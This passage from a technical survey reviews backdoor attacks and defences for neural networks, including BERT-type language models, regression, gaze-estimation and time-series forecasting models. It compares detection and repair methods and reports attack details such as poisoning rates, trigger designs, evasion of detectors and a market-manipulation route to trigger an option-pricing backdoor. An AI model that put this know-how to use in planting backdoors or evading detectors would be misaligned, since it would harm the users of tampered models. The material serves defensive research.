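$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes one and a half times that many top-scoring examples from every label, and retrains from scratch. The method works because two groups with distant means create a large spread along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if

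$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the means of the clean and poisoned groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label's examples, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance within either group. At a share of 5%, the means must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The constants are loose, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

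In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, the method usually missed ten or fewer of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

Both methods assume that the defender has the poisoned training data, can sort it by label, and has enough examples of each label for the poison to form a visible group. These assumptions fail for a user who has only sixteen labelled reviews, or whose data has numbers in place of labels. Both methods also need the model's internal representations of poisoned and clean examples to differ. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single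 pixel, although spectral signatures worked against some triggers of this kind. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a harder case, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images show no visible trigger. The spectral signatures method was allowed to flag 135 of 800 images in a class known to contain 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images.

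Researchers have since applied both ideas to models of program code, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

### Reconstructing the trigger

For a finished model, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), offers a test that needs no training data, only the model and some clean images. Making a clean classifier label every image "cat" normally takes a large change to each image. A backdoor is a shortcut, because a small patch is enough. For each label $t$, the method therefore searches for the smallest patch that sends all images to that label:

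$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The mask $m$ sets how far to overwrite each pixel, the pattern $\Delta$ supplies the new colours, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the patch. The search repeats for every label. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) implements it with up to 300 optimisation steps per label and an added term that favours smooth masks.

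The defender then checks whether one patch is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the calculation. Suppose a classifier with ten labels yields patches of these sizes:

82, 95, 88, 101, **22**, 91, 97, 79, 104, 93

The median is 92. The distances from the median, in ascending order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 12, 13 and 70, and their own median is 7. This is the median absolute deviation, which the test multiplies by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest patch is then

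$$\frac{|22-92|}{1.4826\times 7}\approx 6.7 .$$

An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, so the fifth label is the suspected target. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes this threshold as 95% confidence, but that figure applies to one label at a time. If the patch sizes of clean models followed a normal distribution, about one in five clean models with ten labels would have at least one patch small enough to push its index above 2 by chance.

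The test also fails if the attacker's trigger is large. If the smallest patch were 75 instead of 22, the median and the deviation would stay the same, but the index would be 1.6 and the model would pass. The test can never flag a model with only two labels, as in film reviews, because both patches are equally far from their median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

Neural Cleanse thus assumes a finite list of candidate labels, most of them untouched, and a trigger that a small patch can imitate. Published failures fit these limits:

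- In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a CIFAR-10 model with a nearly invisible trigger had a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model. When the attack covered every label, the index was 1.65.
- The smallest patch may simply depict the class. In one example in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" resembled an aeroplane. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the real patch.
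- *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) tested backdoors that become active only when the user compresses the model. The detector's AUROC exceeded 70% in only 7 of 36 attack settings, and the method did not identify the true target label.
- A pretrained image encoder has no labels to loop over. *BadEncoder* applied the test to the classifiers that users had built on a tampered encoder, and every index was below 2.

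### Repairing the weights

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that triggers activate otherwise dormant neurons. The defender runs clean validation images through the model, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removes them one at a time, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed do nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Pruning then reaches neurons the task needs, and the defender stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

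Liu and colleagues found that the attack success rate collapsed only after they had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by about four points, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that the model uses for clean inputs. Liu and colleagues built this attack, and it defeated pruning. They then followed pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, because a neuron with zero output receives no gradient. But if the attacker moves the backdoor into active neurons to avoid pruning, fine-tuning can change those neurons. The combination reduced the ASR to 0% in some cases and lowered clean accuracy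 by 0.4 points.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, prunes fragile neurons instead of dormant ones. Small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored model's neurons tend to push clean inputs towards the target label. ANP gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 and alternates two steps on a small clean dataset. One step finds the changes within a fixed limit that raise the classification loss most, and the other adjusts the masks to keep the loss low both with and without those changes. The defender then removes the neurons with the lowest mask values. An active neuron can still be fragile, so ANP can find backdoor neurons that a ranking by activity would miss.

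Both methods assume that the backdoor sits in relatively few neurons that the model can do without on its task, and that the defender can measure the harm to clean performance. The first assumption is doubtful for language models because some attacks tie the trigger to a whole output vector or spread the backdoor across layers.

### Filtering inputs

A filter on a running service doesn't need the training data or a repaired model. STRIP makes several altered copies of each input by blending an image with other images or replacing some of a text's words. The predicted labels should vary across copies of a clean input, but a strong trigger survives in most copies and keeps producing the target label. STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain, and flags inputs with unusually low entropy. If the copies of one review average a 60% probability of "negative",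 the entropy is 0.97 bits, and if they average 99%, it is 0.08 bits.

ONION works on the text alone. It uses a separate language model to compute perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. It tries deleting each word in turn and removes the words whose deletion lowers the perplexity sharply. Deleting "cf" from "A warm, funny cf film" might lower the perplexity from 900 to 80, while deleting "funny" would barely change it.

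RAP perturbs every input by inserting a rare word. The defender first adjusts the word's embedding so that inserting it into clean text moderately lowers the model's probability for a protected label, say from 95% to 75%. A trigger keeps that probability high, so a triggered input might drop only from 99% to 98%. RAP flags inputs whose probability barely changes. The defender must be able to change the model's embeddings and must guess which label an attacker would want.

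All three filters rely on the trigger being a small, separable part of the input that dominates the prediction. No word stands out for ONION to delete when the trigger is a fluent sentence, such as "I watched a 3D movie", a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. STRIP's word replacements can destroy a style or structure, after which the model's predictions vary as they would for any other text. RAP leaves the sentence intact and might do better, but only if the style or structure controls the prediction as strongly as a rare word does.

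*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared the filters on four kinds of trigger. The table gives the ASR in percent for BERT (110 million parameters) on SST-2 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Style | Syntax | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 90.4–91.1 |
| ONION | 21.2 | 71.4 | 60.2 | 91.3 | 84.3–87.1 |
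| STRIP | 100 | 99.9 | 56.8 | 86.5 | 87.3–91.1 |
| RAP | 100 | 99.9 | 56.8 | 94.7 | 87.3–91.8 |

ONION's results follow the expected order. The figures for STRIP and RAP need more caution, because Jiang and colleagues used all three methods to clean the training data rather than to screen incoming text. RAP and STRIP should work best against rare-word triggers, so an ASR of 100% on those triggers probably reflects this change of use. The style attack was weak even without a defence, and the comparison omits how often an untampered model mislabels the same rewritten reviews.

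### Backdoor Token Unlearning

Jiang and colleagues' defence, BTU, is for users who train a language model on data that may be poisoned. It works because models learn backdoors quickly. A link from the trigger word "cf" to the label "negative" is much simpler than sentiment in general, so the embedding of "cf" moves further than other embeddings during training. The difference is about ten times larger when the user trains only the embeddings and freezes the rest of the model.

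BTU searches for suspicious tokens (words or word fragments) in three rounds. The first round trains the embeddings inside the full model and identifies the tokens whose embeddings changed most. The second repeats this with a model that has only the embedding layer and the final classifier. The third removes the tokens found in the second round from the data and trains again, which exposes triggers that stronger signals had hidden.

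Deleting every suspicious token would also delete useful words. BTU therefore replaces only the components of a suspicious embedding that moved more than average, using the values of the padding token, a meaningless filler. A short round of training on clean data then repairs the remaining damage.

On film reviews, offensive posts and news headlines, BTU reduced the ASR of rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers from 100% to 0.8–6.0%. It reduced the ASR of style triggers from 52–74% to 5–11%, and that of syntax triggers from 90–100% to 13–37%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. BTU partly works against syntax triggers because the rewritten sentences often contain words like "when" and "if", whose embeddings it can find. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ASR on film reviews after BTU was 5.2% for a fixed-sentence trigger and 22.1% for a syntax trigger.

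CUBE, a text defence related to the older method of activation clustering, did better than BTU in some of these tests. It reduced the success rate of the syntax attack on news headlines to 3.9%, compared with 37.4% for BTU, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Clustering also needs enough poisoned examples to form a cluster. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.7%, a fixed-sentence trigger still worked 89.2% of the time after CUBE, compared with 7.4% after BTU.

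### Patronus

BTU looks for a backdoor as it forms during the user's own training. A task-agnostic backdoor, however, is already in the model when the user downloads it, and it has no target label for a method like Neural Cleanse to test. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts trigger inversion to this case. Some earlier defences look for the attacker's fixed output vector, but fine-tuning shifts the model's outputs, so a vector recorded beforehand may no longer match. Patronus instead searches for the trigger word, which stays the same after fine-tuning.

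The search needs no labels because such backdoors distort the model's summary vectors in a recognisable way. Zhao and colleagues measured this in BERT using cosine similarity. In a clean model, adding a trigger word to a text hardly changed its vector (similarity 0.97). In a backdoored model, the trigger made the vector almost perpendicular to the original (0.08), and different texts with the same trigger had nearly identical vectors (0.99).

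Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts each into a set of clean texts. Its loss is low when texts with the same inserted word have similar vectors and all other pairs have different ones. Words are discrete, so the search cannot adjust them gradually as Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels. Instead it estimates which replacement $w$ from the vocabulary $V$ would lower the loss most:

$$\tilde t=\arg\min_{w\in V}\,(e_w-e_t)^\top\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal L,$$

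where $e_t$ and $e_w$ are the embeddings of the current and proposed words. It repeats this step until the loss settles. A word counts as a trigger if the similarity between texts with and without it is below 0.4 and the similarity among texts that contain it is above 0.9. Patronus then excludes the words it has found and searches again, since these attacks usually plant several triggers.

The user can block inputs that contain the recovered words, or repair the model in one of two ways. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the triggers to the user's training texts but keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pretraining is done before the task is known, and moves the vector of each triggered text back towards the vector of the same text without the trigger.

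Zhao and colleagues tested 15 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT and RoBERTa. The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. After five rounds, it had found 99–100% of single-token triggers and 77–86% of triggers that were longer words. It flagged no backdoors in 15 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18%.

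The next table gives the ASR in percent for BERT after fine-tuning on three tasks. The attack is a version of the one by Shen and colleagues that ties triggers to fixed vectors.

| Defence | Film reviews (SST-2) | Offensive posts (OLID) | News headlines (AG News) | Clean accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 100 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| ONION | 58.0 | 75.8 | 38.5 | 78.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 59.9 | 98.7 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
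| BTU | 83.0 | 100 | 85.8 | 91.5 |
| Patronus, adversarial fine-tuning | 10.2 | 31.1 | 1.4 | 91.6 |
| Patronus, adversarial pretraining | 9.0 | 45.6 | 3.5 | 91.7 |
| Untampered model, no defence | 8.0 | 30.9 | 5.6 | 92.7 |

Adversarial fine-tuning comes close to the standard set by the last row, or betters it, on all three tasks. Adversarial pretraining misses that standard by about 15 points on offensive posts. ONION was used as intended, to screen incoming text, but it still missed more than half of the attacks on film reviews and lowered accuracy by 13 points. BTU's poor results reflect the change of setting more than the quality of the method, which was designed for cases where the user's own data contain the poison.

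Zhao and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the search. The most effective one made the vectors of different triggers more alike, but Patronus still reduced its ASR to about the level of an untampered model on four tasks. The search can return only words, so it cannot find style or syntax triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simple monitor would catch style triggers, because texts rewritten in one style have unusually similar vectors (0.99 on average, against 0.88 for clean texts). They report no detection or false-alarm rates for it, and ordinary users who write in a distinctive style could presumably cause false alarms.

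| Defence | What it assumes | Data the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poison forms a separate group within a label | The full training set, with many examples per label |
| Spectral signatures | Poison shifts a label's examples in one direction | The same, and a limit on the amount of poison |
| Neural Cleanse | A finite list of labels, few of them targets, and a small trigger | Some clean inputs |
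| Fine-pruning | Backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, or fine-tuning can change them | Clean validation and training data |
| ANP | A few fragile neurons carry the backdoor | A small clean labelled set |
| STRIP | The trigger survives changes to the rest of the input | Clean inputs to mix in and set the threshold |
| ONION | The trigger is an out-of-place word | A separate language model and a threshold |
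| RAP | The trigger outweighs an added word, and the defender knows which label to protect | Clean examples of the protected label |
| BTU | The trigger depends on particular tokens, learned during the user's training | The poisoned training set and a little clean data |
| Patronus | Trigger words give different texts nearly the same vector | General clean text, plus task data for adversarial fine-tuning |

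## Models that output numbers, 2021 to 2026

Activation clustering sorts training examples by class label, Neural Cleanse tries every label in turn, and RAP protects a single label. A regression model has no class labels, so a defender has to adapt these methods before running them. This takes more than replacing a label with a number, because a backdoor also works differently inside a regression model.

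### A trigger made of market conditions

Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, attacked a model that prices financial options. Numerical methods can compute these prices accurately but slowly, so a user may train a neural network to imitate them. The paper's example is a down-and-out put, which gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price but becomes worthless if the asset's market price falls to a set barrier. The network has five inputs, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: the barrier and the selling price (both relative to the current market price), the time to expiry, the volatility and the interest rate.

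The trigger here is a small region of ordinary, unmodified inputs. Li and colleagues added 2,000 examples from that region, with prices set 50% too high, to 200,000 correct examples. An attacker could wait until the market came close to the region, then use fake bids to move the volatility into it.

A neural network interpolates smoothly, so inflated prices in one region may also raise prices next to it. To prevent this, the attacker can surround the region with correctly priced examples. The table shows the effect for two regions that differ only in volatility. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output was between 1.4 and 1.6 times the correct price.

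| Region | Mispriced examples | Correct examples around them | Attack success | Mean squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.0307 |
| Lower volatility | 2,000 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.0399 |
| Lower volatility | 2,000 | 8,000 | 96.5% | 0.0315 |
| Higher volatility | 2,000 | 0 | 95.2% | 0.0291 |
| Higher volatility | 2,000 | 8,000 | 84.9% | 0.0372 |

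The attack worked in both regions without the surrounding examples, although the paper's abstract calls them necessary. Adding them brought the clean error almost back to normal at lower volatility, as intended, but made both figures worse at higher volatility. Li and colleagues give one result per setting, with no measure of spread, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Their defence searches for inputs where the network $Y$ disagrees most with the slow but correct method $Z$. From a starting point $x_0$, it climbs the squared error in small steps:

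$$x_{n+1}=x_n+s_n\,\nabla\big|Y(x_n)-Z(x_n)\big|^2 .$$

The search ends at a local maximum of the error. A large error there is suspicious if training data surrounds the point, because the network had nearby examples from which to learn the right price. Far from any training data, the network has to extrapolate, so a large error is unremarkable.

The search started from the 10% of training examples with the largest errors and found 15,847 distinct maxima. Only six lay in or next to the poisoned region. Each of those six had more than 1,100 training examples within a distance of 0.1, while no other maximum had more than 500. The attacker's examples, including the 8,000 correct ones meant to make the attack stealthier, create this density.

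The defender then removes the training examples near the six maxima. This removed 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced examples and only 24 ordinary ones. After retraining, the mean error in the poisoned region fell from 4.16 to 2.54, so much of the backdoor remained. Giving the newly found maxima more weight in retraining cut this error to 1.01 but raised the error on ordinary inputs from 0.109 to 0.135. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by the error on validation data. If those data are clean, this favours a lower weight, which leaves more of the backdoor in place.

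The method also needs the correct answer for every input tried during the search. A pricing method can provide these answers, but no comparable source exists for altered photographs of faces.

### Two obstacles for classifier defences

Image models that output numbers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Du and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sun, Zhang and colleagues on crowd-counting models, in which a trigger makes the model output whatever the attacker has chosen. Du and colleagues also give two reasons why defences for classifiers do not transfer to such models.

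One difficulty in defending regression models is that the defender has no finite list of targets to check. Neural Cleanse can search for a small trigger for each of ten labels, but a gaze direction consists of two angles that vary continuously. Dividing their range into a grid would require many more searches, and a coarse grid might miss the attacker's target.

A classifier gives each label a score, and its last step is to output the label with the highest score, an operation called argmax. Suppose a trigger in a review adds 10 points to the score for "negative", and the rest of the review never shifts the scores by more than 3. "Negative" then always has the highest score, so a few neurons that respond to the trigger are enough for the backdoor to work.

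A regression model has no argmax, so the influence of every neuron that feeds the output shows up in the predicted number. If a trigger adds 10° to the predicted gaze angle, −15° becomes −5° and 20° becomes 30°, and the outputs are as far apart as before. To produce the same angle for every face, the trigger has to cancel the effect of everything else in the picture. That involves all the neurons that feed the output, which is a problem for defences that look for a few compromised neurons.

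### Searching for a constant output

DRMGuard, a defence by Du and colleagues, uses this requirement to detect backdoors. If a model has a backdoor, some small change to the input will give nearly the same output for every image. The defender can search for this change without knowing the output, by looking for one that brings the variance of the outputs across images close to zero.

Suppose a model predicts horizontal gaze angles of −20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20° for five photographs. Their mean is 0° and their variance is 200. After a candidate change to all five photographs, the model predicts 11°, 12°, 12°, 13° and 12°. The variance falls to 0.4, and the new mean of 12° is an estimate of the attacker's target.

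For any guessed target $c$, the mean squared distance of $N$ outputs $a_i$ from the guess is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (a_i-c)^2=\sigma^2+(\bar a-c)^2 ,$$

where $\bar a$ is their mean and $\sigma^2$ their variance. In the example, a guess of 0° gives 144.4 and a guess of 12° gives 0.4. The variance is the distance for the best possible guess, so minimising it is equivalent to trying all targets at once.

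DRMGuard uses a small network $G$ to alter each image $x_i$ into a version $x_i'$, and trains $G$ to minimise

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma^2\big(\{f_j(x_i')\}_{i=1}^N\big)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,r_f .$$

The first term is the variance of the outputs, averaged over the $d$ numbers the model predicts. The second keeps the altered images close to the originals. Because $G$ can alter each image differently, the search can also find triggers that vary between images.

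The term $r_f$ comes from the model's last layer. If $h$ is the vector of neuron activations that enters this layer, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and offset for output $j$, the output is

$$w_j\cdot h+b_j=\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha_j+b_j ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_j$. The weights are fixed, so a constant output requires $\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha_j$ to be constant. Du and colleagues measured both factors in models with four kinds of backdoor on two datasets. The angles varied far less across triggered images than across clean ones, with a ratio of variances between 0.0002 and 0.08. The lengths $\lVert h\rVert$ were less reliable, and in some models they varied more with the trigger than without it. In those models the angles were close to 90°, where the cosine is almost zero and the length hardly affects the output.

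The term $r_f$ is this ratio of angle variances, so a low value means that the altered images resemble triggered ones in the model's internal representations as well as in its outputs.

The search can still go wrong in a clean model, because blurring the eyes in every photograph also makes the predicted gaze nearly constant and changes few pixels. DRMGuard therefore measures how strongly each pixel affects the output and limits how much the search can change the most influential ones. After the search, it flags the model if the average change is smaller than 3% of the total brightness of the brightest clean image.

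### Detection on faces

Du and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models for each condition. Their main dataset, MPIIFaceGaze, contains photographs of 15 people using laptops. They adapted two classifier defences, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, by searching for the target value along with the trigger. FeatureRE looks for a subset of neurons that the trigger controls. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

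| Attack | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Red square in a corner | 27.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Clean Label | The same square, added only to images already near the target | 0.5 | 54.5 | 100 |
| Input-aware | A pattern that differs between images | 30.0 | 56.0 | 100 |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | 94.0 | 56.0 | 100 |
| All four together | | 37.9 | 59.9 | 100 |

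An AUROC of 0.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance, means that Neural Cleanse needed larger changes in almost every backdoored model than in the clean ones, the reverse of what it assumes. A defender could not fix this by reversing the rule, because the assumption held for WaNet.

The adapted Neural Cleanse also searches over all targets, so the variance term alone can't explain DRMGuard's advantage. The angle term and the limit on influential pixels matter at least as much, since removing either one made DRMGuard flag all ten clean models as well as all ten backdoored ones.

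A detector with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify models if its threshold is poorly placed. With a fixed threshold, DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored models for each attack but also flagged one clean model, for an accuracy of 95%. In a larger test with 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, it detected 29 of the backdoored models and flagged five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 17%.

Accuracy varied more between datasets. Against WaNet, it was 95% on MPIIFaceGaze and 70% on ColumbiaGaze, another gaze dataset. It was 100% on Biwi Kinect and 85% on Pandora, two datasets of head positions. On ColumbiaGaze, the method missed two backdoored models and flagged four clean ones. Ten models per group are too few to measure performance at a false-positive rate of 5%.

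### Repair, and an attacker who knows the defence

DRMGuard repairs a flagged model by applying the recovered trigger to clean images, then fine-tuning the model on the images with and without the trigger, all labelled with the correct gaze directions. The next table compares this with other repairs of a model attacked with WaNet. A good repair raises the attack error (AE, the distance between the model's output and the attacker's target) and lowers the defended attack error (DAE, the distance between the output and the correct value). Both are in degrees.

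| Repair | AE | DAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |
| ANP | 4.92 | 13.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| DRMGuard | 15.36 | 3.29 |

A clean model has an error of 2.35° on ordinary images, which is a reasonable target for DAE. Fine-pruning and ANP, which remove particular neurons, both left the model with an error of more than 13°. This fits the argument that the backdoor is not confined to a small group of neurons.

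Plain fine-tuning worked much better than expected from its record on language models. It achieved 92% of DRMGuard's reduction in DAE without searching for a trigger. It used clean images equal to 10% of the dataset, or about 4,500 photographs, and many users will have fewer. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on only one attack. DRMGuard also worked on the other three, with a DAE between 2.51 and 3.59.

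An attacker who knows about DRMGuard can train the backdoor so that the angles vary as much for triggered images as for clean ones. When Du and colleagues added a mild penalty to WaNet's training to encourage this, DRMGuard's detection accuracy stayed at 95%, but the backdoor became weaker, with AE rising from 1.51 to 5.71.

### Tape on a face

In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) applied the same search to more models and to a physical trigger. They trained 20 clean models for each of two gaze datasets, and 20 backdoored ones for each of five attacks. Detection accuracy averaged 92.5% on MPIIFaceGaze and 94.5% on GazeCapture, a collection of 2.5 million phone-camera images from more than 1,450 people. Almost all the errors were false alarms, on three of the 20 clean MPIIFaceGaze models and two of the 20 clean GazeCapture models.

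For the physical test, they pasted white squares onto the faces in training images and set the target gaze to straight ahead. Four volunteers then sat in front of a webcam and followed a red square around the corners of a monitor, with and without white tape on their faces. The table gives the average distance in degrees between the predicted gaze and the attacker's target.

| Condition | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
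|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no tape | 17.1 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 9.77 |
| Backdoored model, tape | 1.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Repaired model, tape | 15.9 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 7.6 |

The third row should be compared with the first, which shows how far the volunteers' gaze normally was from the target. For each person, the repaired model's distance was within about two degrees of the normal one. These distances do not measure errors in the predicted gaze, but the repaired model's predictions again formed four clusters that matched the corners of the screen. The search took about 12 minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and the repair took 100 seconds.

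The later experiments also included a stronger version of the evasive attack, with 50 times the penalty. Detection accuracy fell to 67.5%, but AE rose to 10.8°. Du and colleagues consider an attack that misses its target by this much ineffective, which is true if the attacker needs a particular direction. But DAE was still 12.8°, so the trigger still caused large errors. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted a driver-monitoring system to lose track of the driver's eyes.

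The threshold is also hard to set in practice. The 3% threshold is the average change across ten clean models minus two standard deviations. For head positions, the threshold was 5%. A user who has downloaded one suspicious model has no such set of clean models, and training them would defeat the purpose of the download. A large trigger can also exceed any fixed threshold, as it can with Neural Cleanse.

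### Forecasts with a planted shape

A forecasting model outputs many numbers at once. For example, it might take the last hour of readings from hundreds of traffic sensors and predict the next hour for each. The attacker tries to make the forecasts for a few chosen sensors follow a particular pattern over time, such as a sudden peak.

BackTime, an attack introduced by Lin, Liu and colleagues in 2024, poisons the model's training data. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. At selected moments, the attacker replaces the latest readings of the chosen sensors with a trigger and the readings that follow with the target shape. The shape is added to the last genuine reading, so if that reading is 100 and the shape is (0, 20, 40, 20, 0), the readings after the trigger become 100, 120, 140, 120, 100. A separate network designs a trigger for each moment, using the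 correlations between sensors. In the standard setting, the attack alters 3% of the moments and 30% of the sensors.

BackTime's published tests cover forecasts of up to 12 steps. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to 720 steps in *BadTime*. Longer forecasts make the attack harder because the influence of a short trigger fades over time and the poisoned values make up a tiny share of the training data. With their default settings, the attacker poisons 10% of the samples and changes 10% of the variables in each, for 52 of 96 steps. That is about 0.5% of the numbers the model learns to predict.

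BadTime counters the fading by spreading the trigger over several variables that strongly influence the target variables, and by timing each part to match the delay before that variable affects the targets. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. Because poisoned values are scarce, BadTime also splits the training loss into three parts: one for clean samples, one for the target variables of poisoned samples, and one for their other variables. The attacker can then set the weight of the backdoor directly, so it doesn't depend only on the poisoning rate.

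BadTime poisons some samples whose real future already resembles the target shape and others whose future is as different from it as possible. The similar samples are easy to learn, but the model might learn to predict the shape from the rest of the input instead of the trigger. The dissimilar samples prevent this because only their trigger predicts the shape.

Xiang and colleagues report that BadTime's forecasts were on average 57% closer to the target shape than BackTime's, while the error on clean inputs changed by less than 1%. The attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 1%. BackTime is a weak baseline for these longer forecasts because its designers aimed at short ones. The attacker in BadTime also controls the training service to which the victim sends data and a model design, whereas the attacker in BackTime needs only the data.

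### TimeGuard

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 classifier defences to forecasting before designing their own. The next table gives results against BackTime, averaged over three forecasting models, on PEMS03, a set of readings from 358 traffic sensors in California. AE is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target shape, in the units of the readings. The PDB defence plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's.

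| Defence | Error on clean inputs | AE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Spectral signatures and similar filters score each sample as a whole. When the attacker alters only some of the sensors, the unaltered ones dominate the model's internal vector for the sample and hide the change. Other defences flag samples that the model learns unusually quickly. These fail because the loss on poisoned and clean samples becomes almost the same within a few rounds of training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the output is continuous and partly because training samples overlap, so one altered stretch of data appears in many of them.

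Filters on incoming data did no better. STRIP had an AUROC of 50.1% against BackTime on the traffic data, about the same as chance. It took 278 seconds to process 200 samples, compared with 2.5 seconds for the model alone.

TimeGuard decides separately for each sensor whether to trust a stretch of data, so one bad sensor does not discredit the others. It needs no verified clean data, and it builds up a trusted pool during training:

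1. Train a second model to run time backwards and reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker taught a link from trigger to target shape but not the reverse, so poisoned stretches tend to be harder to reconstruct. Keep the 20% with the lowest error.
2. Measure how closely each stretch resembles its nearest neighbours from the same sensor. Poisoned stretches share a shape, so they are unusually alike. Keep the 20% that are most distinctive.
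3. Train the forecasting model for ten rounds on the stretches that pass both tests.
4. Train for another 90 rounds, gradually enlarging the pool to half of the data. At each stage, pick out distinctive stretches first, then admit those with the lowest forecasting error.

The score in the second step is

$$S(x_i)=\frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_K(i)}\big(1-r_\omega(x_i,x_j)\big),$$

where $\mathcal N_K(i)$ contains the $K$ nearest neighbours of $x_i$ and $r_\omega$ is a correlation that gives most weight to the readings around the boundary between past and future, where trigger and target meet.

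When TimeGuard did not judge each sensor separately, AE against BackTime fell from 39.3 to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. AE fell to 22.9 when the last step chose new data by forecasting error alone. TimeGuard helped less when an attacker trained BackTime to pass the backward test and to make the poisoned stretches less alike. AE was then 30.6 with TimeGuard and 15.3 without it. Training with TimeGuard took about 1.6 times as long as usual.

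Nguyen and colleagues state that TimeGuard keeps the error on clean inputs within 5% of the undefended model's. This holds for the traffic data and for weather data, where the error fell. But on ETTm1, a dataset on electricity transformers, the error rose by 8% with a simple fixed trigger and by 14% with BackTime. With BackTime, TimeGuard was also barely better than PDB on this dataset (an AE of 1.44 against 1.42).

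A larger gap is that Nguyen and colleagues do not report DAE. They judge repairs by AE and by the error on clean inputs, so readers cannot tell whether forecasts on triggered inputs become correct or are wrong in a new way, as the gaze predictions were after fine-pruning. TimeGuard could fail in a similar way despite its high AE, though its low error on clean inputs makes that less likely.

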